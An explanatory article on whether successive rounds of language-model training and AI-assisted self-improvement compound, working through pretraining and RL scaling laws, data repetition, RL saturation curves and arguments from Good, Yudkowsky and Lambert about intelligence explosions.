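# Do Successive Rounds of Training and Self-Improvement Compound? The Evidence on Returns to Training Effort

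## What it means for training gains to compound

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and then, with further training, to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Developers train it in stages, each starting from where the last one ended. They also feed the outputs of models back into training, and they now use finished models to help build the next ones. Many people who follow this process say that its gains compound, meaning that each round of training makes the next more productive and capability climbs ever faster. Others expect each round to yield less than the one before. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about the word "compound", which people use for several claims with quite different consequences.

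### Stages and loops

Pretraining comes first. The model works through a vast body of text, and at every point it assigns probabilities to the next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that actually follows gets a higher probability. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as

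$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss is this quantity per token with its sign reversed, so lower is better. A model that gives the right token a probability of one in four every time has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. At one in two the loss falls to 0.69.

Pretraining usually takes most of the calculation that goes into training. Researchers call this calculation compute and count it in floating-point operations. Because a full-sized run is expensive, developers do small ones first and fit a scaling law to the results. A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss or performance from compute, data or model size.

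*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models. The largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then mid-trained on about 1.9 trillion. Mid-training is the same prediction task on more carefully chosen material, in this case with more long documents, reasoning, code and records of AI agents at work. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it serves less to add knowledge than to instil habits that later training can strengthen, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working.

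Post-training takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. A verifier judges the attempts. It may be a proof checker, a test suite, an answer key, another model or the model itself. A common measure of the result is pass@1, the share of problems the model solves in one attempt. Developers often do supervised fine-tuning before RL, but not always. For its largest model, the K2 team trained five specialists by RL, merged them into one model, and then fine-tuned that model on demonstrations to close the remaining gaps.

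Later stages of training depend on what the model can already do after earlier ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning (RL), says that RL "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". If every attempt at a problem fails, all of them earn the same reward, which gives no basis for reinforcing one over another.

In RL, a model learns from its own outputs, and model outputs can also be used in other stages of training. The K2 team generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining. Two of its smaller models tended to get stuck repeating themselves, so the team added a short training stage built from their repetitive outputs. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on such loops and found the same terms used for very different systems, from those that revise a draft answer to those that conduct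 AI research. The difference matters for compounding because revising a draft improves one answer without changing the model.

In the widest feedback loop, an AI laboratory uses its models to help develop their successors. In May 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses this figure alongside older predictions of runaway AI. Claude may not account for a similarly large share of the progress, because the speed of progress also depends on experiments, computing power and judgement.

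### Three claims in one word

The modest claim about successive stages of training is that their gains add up. If a pretrained model starts at 100 on some scale of capability, and mid-training adds 20 points and RL then adds 20 more, the model ends at 140. Either stage would have added its 20 points without the other.

A stronger claim is that each stage multiplies the previous stage's result, as in ordinary compound interest. If each stage adds 20%, 100 becomes 120 and then 144. RL adds 24 points instead of the 20 it would have added to the original model, but only because it starts from a larger base. Its rate of return is 20% in both cases.

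The strongest claim is that each stage raises the return to the next. For example, mid-training might raise a model's score by 20%, from 100 to 120, and enable RL to add 30%, which brings the score to 156. If RL then enables a further stage to add 40%, the score reaches 218. Three stages that each added 20% would bring it to 173, and three that each added 20 points would bring it to 160.

After two stages the figures are 140, 144 and 156. The gap between adding and multiplying is small enough to be lost in benchmark noise, so a developer who sees only the final score cannot tell which process produced it. The choice of units also matters, because multiplying looks exactly like adding on a logarithmic scale.

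### Gains that feed on gains

When the same kind of round repeats many times, the useful number is the ratio between one gain and the next. Let the first round bring a gain $g$, and let every later round bring $r$ times the gain of the round before it. After $n$ rounds the total is

$$g\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = g\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r} \qquad (r \neq 1).$$

If $r$ is below 1, the term $r^n$ shrinks towards zero and the total gain approaches $g/(1-r)$. With a first gain of 10 points and $r = 0.5$, the gains run 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. Their total approaches 20, twice the first gain, so a model that began at 100 stays below 120 however many rounds follow. With $r = 0.9$ the limit is ten times the first gain, and the same model approaches 200. At $r = 1$ every round adds another 10 points and there is no ceiling. Above 1 each gain is larger than the last, as with the multiplying stages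 in the earlier example, where gains of 20, 24 and 28.8 correspond to $r = 1.2$.

So a process can feed on itself in every round and still come to a halt, and this is hard to see coming in the early rounds. After three rounds, the total gain is 27 points at $r = 0.9$, 30 at $r = 1$ and 33 at $r = 1.1$. After thirty rounds, it is 96, 300 and 1,645. The formula also assumes that $r$ stays constant and that every round costs the same. If a developer spends ten times as much on each round as on the last, steady gains may come from the growing budget, and the ratio at equal spending could be well below 1.

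*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on $k$, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. While $k$ was below 1, each small withdrawal of the control rod made the neutron level rise and then settle. At $k = 1.0006$, the level kept climbing and doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had reached the same $k$ on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of compounding therefore depends on the length of each round as well as the ratio. Rounds of model training are long; post-training alone took 13.3 days for the largest *K2-Horizon* model.

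### From Good's explosion to Lambert's losses

The strong claim is older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restates the argument as a chain in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one.

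Good's argument requires each machine to improve on its parent, but total progress can still level off if the improvements shrink quickly enough. Suppose a machine designs a successor 8% better than itself, which designs one 4% better, which designs one 2% better, and so on. The whole line ends about 17% above where it began. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow for a similar reason. They argue that it need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. They state the exact condition for an explosion in terms of elasticities, which measure how strongly each output responds to each input.

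Yudkowsky put the claim in simple mathematical form in the 2008 essay *Hard Takeoff*. In $y = mt$, a constant effort $m$ produces improvement $y$ in proportion to time $t$, like the interest from a bond when the owner spends it. In $dy/dt = my$, the rate of improvement grows with the improvement already made, as when the owner buys more bonds with the interest. The solution is the exponential $y = e^{mt}$. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky warns that using gains to produce more gains does not always compound. Someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys one $10,000 bond with a $500 coupon has used earnings to raise earnings, but total income over $t$ years still grows linearly, as $100,500t$ instead of $100,000t$. Similarly, a compiler that optimises its own code speeds itself up once and then has nothing further to gain.

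Yudkowsky inferred from these equations that an AI able to rewrite its own design would either soon stop improving or improve explosively, because anything in between would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. That inference seems hasty. If the rate of improvement is the square root of the current level, $dy/dt = \sqrt{y}$, then $y$ grows roughly as $t^2/4$, which has no ceiling and never explodes. Any power between zero and one gives similar intermediate growth. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion* that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without accelerating growth. Yudkowsky agreed that a loop need not take off, and that with sublinear returns it runs slower than the process without the loop.

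METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which models help produce better models, while others reserve it for full autonomy or for growth faster than exponential.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers build language models, accepts that models help to improve their successors but doubts that this will make progress explosive. Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026) argues that explosive progress would require models to keep producing better models, each improvement to be bigger than the last, and the loop to continue without losing efficiency. Lambert expects friction to prevent this and progress to be closer to linear than exponential. One reason is that AI agents are good at improving a single metric, such as the loss on held-out text, but a good researcher has to make many ideas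 work together, and a lower loss does not guarantee a more useful model. Another is that adding agents brings diminishing returns, which Lambert explains with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If parallel workers can share 90% of a job, ten of them finish it 5.3 times as fast as one and a hundred finish it 9.2 times as fast, but no number of them can reach ten times because the remaining 10% still takes just as long. The third reason is that people still decide which projects get computing power, and they compete for it.

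Lambert argues from experience and analogy and does not estimate $r$, and a recent result already challenges the point about narrowness. Ramez Naam notes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that by September 2026 an OpenAI system had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) treats progress in mathematics as an exception, arguing that current methods solve problems people know how to state but carry over poorly to harder problems where a verifier can check only part of the work. Lambert's view would change if AI made foundational breakthroughs that required imagination.

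Lambert's straight line is less pessimistic than it sounds, since a straight line has $r = 1$ and no ceiling. But Lambert also expects costs to rise exponentially and AI's help to go into keeping up with them. If keeping progress on that line takes ever more spending, the same amount of effort yields less over time.

### The test

The underlying question in this dispute, which experiments can address, is whether earlier effort raises or lowers what the next unit of effort produces. Yudkowsky posed it by imagining $10,000 falling from the sky and asking whether later earnings then grow faster. The 2008 essay applied this to chip-making by asking how much the eighteen-month doubling time of chip technology would change if Intel's engineers had computers from ten years earlier or ten years ahead. Yudkowsky guessed a month or so in either direction, which would make the feedback loop weak. A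 commenter answered that nobody could simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998, but neither of them had measurements.

Developers can test how the gains from different training stages combine. Suppose a fixed amount of RL raises a base model's score from 100 to 120. A second copy of the base model gets extra mid-training, which raises its score to 110, and then the same RL. If it finishes at 130, RL has added the same 20 points, so the gains add. If it finishes at 132, RL has added the same 20%, so the gains multiply. A higher score means that mid-training raised the return to RL. A score of 125 means that mid-training lowered that return, since RL added only 15 points, even though this copy is still the best of the models. Joint scaling laws express this dependence through an interaction term.

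Earlier training can make later training more effective or less. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes an experiment called OctoThinker, in which the same RL recipe produced strong reasoning gains in Qwen models and none in Llama models. The guide attributes the difference to Qwen's reasoning-heavy mid-training. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) warn in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that very long supervised fine-tuning can leave a model less able to learn from RL afterwards. Some results are ambiguous. The K2 team found that for its 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models, a coding specialist turned out better when it started from a checkpoint already trained on mathematics. The coding stage may have produced a larger gain, or it may only have started from a higher point.

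## What more training buys within a single stage

To judge whether one stage of training raises the return to another, a developer needs to know what each stage yields by itself. Pretraining and RL both bring diminishing returns to compute. Pretraining loss keeps falling slowly for as long as fresh text lasts, while RL scores climb much faster and then usually level off, though researchers disagree about how soon.

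### The pretraining power law

The simplest scaling law for pretraining is

$$L = A\,X^{-a} + E$$

Here $L$ is the loss on text the model has not seen, and $X$ is whatever the developer increases: compute, parameters or tokens. $E$ is the floor, the loss that remains however large $X$ becomes, because even a perfect predictor could not always predict a writer's next word. The other term is the reducible loss. $A$ is its size when $X$ is 1, and the scaling exponent $a$ sets how fast it shrinks as $X$ grows. Multiplying $X$ by ten multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-a}$, whatever the starting value of $X$.

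Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues established curves of this kind for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues refined them in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), where the reducible loss has two parts:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, attribute the middle term to a model too small to represent the patterns of language, and the last term to too little text. Researchers call this formula the Chinchilla law, after a model that Hoffmann's team trained. A training run takes about $6ND$ floating-point operations, so for any compute budget the formula gives a best split between model size and text. Kaplan's team advised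 putting most of a larger budget into a larger model, while Hoffmann's found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same pace, with about twenty tokens per parameter.

Recent fitted values show how much each increase in compute buys. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and found $\alpha = 0.283$, $\beta = 0.435$ and a floor of 1.35. If the developer always splits the budget in the best way, the two parts of the reducible loss shrink at the same rate, and the exponent for compute is $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, about 0.17. Each tenfold increase then leaves 67% of the reducible loss. Suppose a developer starts with a reducible loss of exactly 1:

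| Compute | Reducible loss | Removed by the last tenfold increase | Total loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | 2.35 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.02 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 1.80 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 1.66 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 1.56 | 21% |

Each tenfold increase in training compute lowers loss by only 67% as much as the previous one ($r = 0.67$). The gains shrink much faster when compute is added in equal amounts. Going from 1 unit to 2 lowers loss by 0.11, while going from 10 to 11 lowers it by only 0.01. Halving the reducible loss takes 57 times the compute. These figures depend on small models and an uncertain fit. The 95% intervals around the two exponents imply that roughly 62% to 72% of the reducible loss remains after each tenfold increase. Throughout that range, loss falls predictably, but the gains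 from extra compute do not compound.

### When fresh text runs short

The table assumes the developer can always find more text. Under the same fit, each tenfold increase in compute calls for about two and a half times as many tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year while web text grows by only 3%. Over five years, that would mean about a thousand times the compute and 16% more text.

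The usual remedy is to train on the same text several times. Each pass is an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues measured what the extra passes were worth in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), they found that up to about four epochs did almost no harm compared with fresh text, that useful gains continued to about 16 epochs, and that the gains ended at 40. Their formula replaces the number of tokens with an effective number

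$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

where $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ the number of repeats after the first pass, and $R^*$ a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If $R^*$ were 15, four epochs would be worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 would be worth 10.5, and 40 would be worth 14.9. No number of epochs could be worth more than 16.

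Qin and colleagues found that $R^*$ varies between models. Larger models gain less from repetition, as do models with plenty of fresh text per parameter. At twenty tokens per parameter, their fitted formula implies that repetition can add at most the equivalent of fresh text about 19 times the size of the original dataset for a model of 14 million parameters, and about 4 times for one of 600 million. For the larger model, even unlimited repetition would only halve the part of the loss that comes from too little data. Extrapolated to 7 billion parameters, the formula implies that this part would fall by only about a third. By the same extrapolation, the popular rule of training for four epochs suits only models of around 3 billion parameters with a standard amount of text, and larger models should be trained for fewer epochs.

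The team also had a small language model paraphrase each document up to 16 times. Training on paraphrases worked better than plain repetition for the smallest models but worse for larger ones, and the fitted formula predicts that paraphrases become ineffective from about 7 billion parameters. That prediction goes well beyond the evidence. When the team fitted the formula to its two smallest model sizes and predicted the others, the typical error was about 8% of the loss. For a loss of 2.7, that is about 0.2, roughly the reduction from the second tenfold increase in compute in the table above. The paraphrasing model also had only 1.7 billion parameters, and a more capable one might produce more useful text.

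Repetition can also do harm. A model that sees the same text too often overfits, meaning that it memorises the text and becomes worse at predicting anything new. The formula of Muennighoff's team cannot express this, because in it extra epochs never raise the loss. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models for up to 16 epochs and added a penalty to the Chinchilla law, in its simplest form

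$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its unique text. In the fuller version that fits best, each further repeat does more damage than the last. When a developer has a large compute budget but little text, past some point they should therefore train a bigger model for fewer epochs. To test this, the team trained the model that each law predicted would be best for the same 500 million unique tokens and budget of $2\times10^{19}$ operations. The Chinchilla law, which counts repeats as fresh text, led to a model with 700 million parameters, trained for ten epochs, that reached a perplexity of 20.4. (Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, so lower is better.) The new law led to a model with 2.2 billion parameters, trained for three epochs, that reached 17.7.

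Repetition eventually hurts in Lovelace's fits but only stops helping in Qin's. Much of the difference probably comes from weight decay, a setting that discourages memorising by shrinking a model's parameters slightly at every step. Qin's team tuned it, trying values up to 1.6. Lovelace's team found that raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

Kim and colleagues asked how far better training methods could reduce loss if text were fixed at 200 million tokens and compute were unlimited. With a standard recipe, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. With weight decay about thirty times the usual value, larger models kept improving, and the fitted curve approached a loss of 3.43 as size went to infinity. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained 300-million-parameter models gave a limit of 3.34, and three of them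 together beat the limit for a single model of any size. The standard recipe would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match the limit of their best combination of methods.

So the limit set by data depends partly on the training method, and a better method can lower it. But each method in this experiment approached its own limit, so the better methods moved to a lower curve that still had diminishing returns. The experiment was also tiny. The largest *K2-Horizon* model was trained on about 75,000 times as many tokens, and Kim's forecast that the advantage will persist with more text is an extrapolation.

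### RL curves and their ceilings

RL results usually come as scores between 0 and 100%, so they must flatten eventually. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how. Most of their runs trained a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 steps, they measured its average pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from training. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, fitted the results well:

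$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{s}}$$

$R_0$ is the score before RL, and $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the score approaches as compute $C$ grows. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the midpoint, the compute needed for half of the total gain. The steepness $s$ sets how steeply the score rises around the midpoint and how soon it flattens after it.

The team's longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000, leaving out the earliest stretch, and got a ceiling of 64.5% and a steepness of 1.70. The second half of the run followed that curve closely. A power law fitted to the same data predicted an eventual score of 100%, or 74% when the fit started later. Three repeats of a smaller run suggested a margin of error of about two points on the fitted ceiling.

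With a steepness of 1.70, an RL run has made 2% of its eventual gain at a tenth of the midpoint compute, 50% at the midpoint, and 98% at ten times the midpoint. The first tenfold increase after the midpoint therefore adds almost half of the eventual gain from RL in that setting, and the next adds less than 2%. In the pretraining example, the second tenfold increase still added two-thirds as much as the first. The comparison is loose because the RL curve measures success on a particular kind of problem, while the pretraining curve measures average error over all kinds of text.

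One cause of the flattening is the shrinking supply of useful problems. A problem is useless for RL if the model always solves it or never solves it, and as the model improves, it always solves a larger share of its problems. When Khatri's team stopped reusing problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time, the performance ceiling rose.

Other changes moved the ceiling too. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but led to a higher final score, and larger batches had a similar effect. A developer who compares recipes in short runs can therefore pick the wrong one. Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, also had a much higher ceiling and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the RL compute.

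However, these improvements overlapped. After combining the best choices into one recipe, the team reversed them one at a time, and the ceiling stayed almost the same each time. Even the arithmetic fix, which added nine points in the earlier recipe, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the others were in place. Each change still helped, but mainly by making training faster. The combined effect of separate improvements to RL may therefore be much smaller than their sum.

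### A plateau or a straight line

Some researchers describe the same kind of run with a log-linear law:

$$R(C) = R_0 + b\,\log\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that in April 2026 Meta reported log-linear gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model. A percentage score cannot rise in a straight line forever, but the line might hold over every budget a developer can afford.

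The two laws are hard to tell apart because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. If $q$ is the share of the total gain made so far, the slope of the sigmoid against the logarithm of compute is proportional to $q(1-q)$. That product is 0.25 at the midpoint and still 0.21 when the run has made 30% or 70% of its gain. It falls to 0.09 at 90%. Take a model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and a steepness of 1.70, and compare its sigmoid with a straight line that has the same slope at the midpoint:

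| Compute, as a multiple of the midpoint | Sigmoid | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 28% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 51% | 52% |
| 4 | 57% | 64% |
| 10 | 59% | 79% |

The laws differ by about one point over a fourfold range around the midpoint, too little to detect through ordinary noise. At ten times the midpoint, they differ by twenty points.

In October 2026 Cheng and colleagues tested both laws beyond the training steps used to fit them. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, with GRPO, a common RL algorithm. One run used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other added 5,000 coding problems. Both laws fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. The team then continued each run to step 350, which brought total compute to nearly twice the amount used for fitting.

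The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line than the mixed run, which levelled off. The log-linear law increasingly overestimated the mixed run's average score and its results on several benchmarks, including two sets of mathematics tests and one set of planning tasks. Predictions were more reliable for mathematics than for coding and planning.

The mixed run may have been further along its curve. By step 200 it had reached 46% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, while the mathematics run had reached 33%. It had also been gaining faster, at about 22 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 13 for the mathematics run. A run that gains faster may reach its ceiling sooner, so the mathematics run may level off later. Two runs of one model are too few to tell, and doubling the compute is a weak test of laws whose predictions differ clearly only over larger ranges.

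A good fit also doesn't establish where the ceiling is. Two curves fitted the mixed run's scores on a coding benchmark well, but the fitted ceiling was 48.5% when the team measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it counted training steps. On one mathematics benchmark, the fitted ceiling for the mathematics run was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed. Khatri's estimate deserves more trust because the later half of a much longer run confirmed it, but it applies to held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems.

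Cheng and colleagues also suggest why both formulas work. In their simplified model, the AI system picks a strategy and then carries it out, and RL raises the probability of strategies that succeed. Gains slow once the system picks a good strategy most of the time. Over a limited stretch of training, both the sigmoid and the straight line approximate the resulting curve to within a few percentage points. The proof does not establish which one holds over a long training run.

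Even if the optimistic law is right, RL does not compound in this sense. Each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the one before, so the return on an extra GPU-hour is inversely proportional to the hours already used.

### Why GRPO levels off

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the rewards. It then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Many versions add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

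Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, derive the shape of the training curve from these rules. They assume that the model's average reward is enough to describe its state, and they let $e$ stand for the distance between that reward and its final value. Near the end point, the distance follows the equation of a weight on a spring moving through thick fluid:

$$m\,\ddot{e} + c\,\dot{e} + k\,e = \text{noise}$$

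The force $k$ pulls the reward towards its final value, $c$ acts as friction, and $m$ acts as inertia. Inertia comes partly from momentum, a standard technique that carries some of each training update into the next. It also comes from delay, when the copy of the model that produces the attempts lags behind the one in training. Delay also reduces friction, and too much delay makes training unstable.

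In the borderline case where the reward settles as fast as possible without overshooting, the solution is

$$R(t) = R_\infty - (R_\infty - R_0)(1+\omega t)\,e^{-\omega t}$$

where $t$ counts training steps and $\omega$ sets the speed. The curve starts flat and is steepest at $t = 1/\omega$, when the model has made 26% of its gain. It has made 91% by four times that point and 98% by six times. A simpler exponential curve, which earlier work had used, rises fastest at the very start and so misses the slow beginning.

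On this account, RL saturates when the rewards pushing the model towards better answers are balanced by the penalty holding it near its starting point. Ghosh's team takes the existence of this balance point from earlier work by Youssef Mroueh and estimates its height from each training curve, so the formula cannot forecast a plateau before training begins. The penalty also cannot be the only cause of saturation, because Khatri's recipe had no such penalty and its curve still levelled off.

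The formula explained at least 91% of the variation in training rewards for three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. All three trained on grade-school arithmetic problems, and the training adjusted only a small set of added parameters. This fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Cheng's two rival laws fitted their data even better and then diverged. The team tested its predictions about instability only in a toy problem where its central assumption holds exactly.

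Using more compute to raise the number of attempts per problem from 4 to 16 made the curve less noisy but left its average path and plateau almost unchanged. The extra attempts also brought training and held-out scores closer together.

### Growing the model along with the training

The sigmoid and the GRPO formula both describe training a fixed model on fixed data, but a developer with a bigger RL budget can also enlarge the model. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied that choice at Google DeepMind. They trained agents to play two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax, so their numbers may not carry over to language models.

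For each compute budget, the team trained agents of several sizes and found the best size, which grew as compute to the power of about 0.43 in Craftax and 0.44 in Starpilot. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 2.7 times as large and trains on about 3.7 times as much play. The best batch size also grew as a power of compute, while the best learning rate hardly changed. In Craftax, these rules predicted well even for a budget ten times larger than any used in the fit. The predicted settings gave an average score of 63.5, against 64.8 for the best settings the team found by searching.

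Average game scores were too irregular to extrapolate, so the team ranked its agents with Elo, the chess rating system, by counting how often each agent outscored each of the others on the same set of levels. The best agent's rating rose by about 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, this means each agent would beat one trained with a tenth of the compute about four times out of five. The team used these scaling laws to train a much larger agent, which set a record of 54.0% on the Craftax benchmark.

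The straight line here is consistent with Khatri's plateau, because an Elo rating has no maximum and the model in these experiments grew with the budget. The trend in Craftax was uneven, however, and over one range of budgets the best model size fell as compute rose. Zheng and colleagues link this to interference between the skills the agent is learning, and they argue that some RL environments may have no scaling law.

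### The one-time catch-up in RL compute

RL budgets for language models have recently grown faster than total training budgets can grow. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, which Khatri and colleagues estimate at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok-3 and Grok-4.

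A tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute modestly only while RL is a small share of it. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and RL takes 3.75, as for R1-Zero. Ten times as much RL takes 37.5 units and raises the total from 103.75 to 137.5, an increase of a third. Another tenfold increase takes RL to 375 units and the total to 475, about three and a half times as much. A third tenfold increase would multiply the total by about eight. From then on, RL compute can grow only about as fast as total training compute. If that total grew fourfold each year, the rate Kim and colleagues cite for pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL would take about 20 months.

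If this is right, part of the rapid progress since the first reasoning models came from a one-time catch-up. Under the log-linear law, each further tenfold increase would still add the same number of points, but it would take longer and cost far more. Under the sigmoid, each increase would also add fewer points, unless the developer raised the ceiling with a larger model, better problems or a better recipe.

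How much of the catch-up remains is uncertain. In June 2026 Ghosh and colleagues still described the scale of RL with the same DeepSeek figure and the same two increases, none of which gives RL's share for a model released in 2026. If o1's RL compute started near R1-Zero's 3.75% of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase would have brought o3's to more than a third. A further increase of less than threefold would then have made the two equal. If o1 started much lower, RL had more room to grow before matching pretraining.

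This argument leaves out how efficiently developers use compute. Khatri's team reached the same ceiling with noticeably less compute after reducing processor idle time, and a stronger pretrained model may get more out of each hour of RL. For the earlier pace to continue after the catch-up ends, such improvements would have to supply whatever part of each tenfold increase the total budget no longer covers.

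## How the gains from two training stages combine

Each stage has diminishing returns on its own, but more of one stage could still make the other more productive. To test this, researchers train many copies of a model with different amounts of each stage and fit a joint scaling law to the results. The published laws differ. A longer first stage mostly lowers the return on a second stage of pretraining or leaves it unchanged, while longer pretraining seems to raise the return on RL.

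### Three forms of the law

Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the number of tokens in the first and second stages, $L$ the final loss on the second stage's kind of text, and $E$ its floor. In an additive law each stage has its own term:

$$L = A\,D_1^{-a_1} + F\,D_2^{-a_2} + E$$

The second stage reduces the loss by the same amount regardless of how long the first stage lasted. It cannot make up for a short first stage because it does not change the first term.

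In a multiplicative law the two stages share a term:

$$L = A\,D_1^{-a_1} D_2^{-a_2} + E$$

A given increase in $D_2$ now removes a fixed share of the reducible loss. If the share is 20%, two such increases cut a reducible loss of 1.0 to 0.8 and then to 0.64. The gains are 0.20 and 0.16. Each gain is 0.8 times the last, so their total can never exceed 1.0. With compound interest, the gains grow instead, because each is a share of what has already built up. A better first stage leaves less reducible loss, so the same increase in $D_2$ removes less.

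The third form adds an interaction term, which lets the exponent for one stage depend on the size of the other:

$$L = A\,D_1^{-a_1} D_2^{-a_2 + a_3 \ln D_1} + E$$

If $a_3$ is positive, a longer first stage lowers even the share of the loss that the second stage removes. If $a_3$ is negative, the share rises, and the stages reinforce each other. A longer second stage changes the share that the first stage removes in the same way, because $D_2^{a_3 \ln D_1}$ and $D_1^{a_3 \ln D_2}$ are equal.

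Suppose the same second stage follows a weaker base model with a reducible loss of 1.0 and a stronger one with 0.8. The percentages for the two interacting cases are invented:

| Form | Weaker base | Stronger base | Gain from the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1.0 to 0.80 | 0.8 to 0.60 | 0.20 in both |
| Multiplicative | 1.0 to 0.80 | 0.8 to 0.64 | 0.20, then 0.16 |
| Interacting, share falls to 12% | 1.0 to 0.80 | 0.8 to 0.70 | 0.20, then 0.10 |
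| Interacting, share rises to 30% | 1.0 to 0.80 | 0.8 to 0.56 | 0.20, then 0.24 |

Only the last row meets the condition for the strongest claim about compounding. Even to match the first stage's absolute gain, the second stage would have to remove 25% of the stronger model's reducible loss instead of 20%.

### The first multiplicative laws

The multiplicative form came from work on fine-tuning. Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, pretrained image-recognition networks on computer-generated pictures and fine-tuned them on photographs. With $n$ synthetic images and $s$ real ones, the error followed

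$$L = \delta\,(\gamma + n^{-\alpha})\,s^{-\beta}$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets a plateau. Past some point, adding more synthetic images stops helping, because they differ from photographs in ways that a larger number doesn't change.

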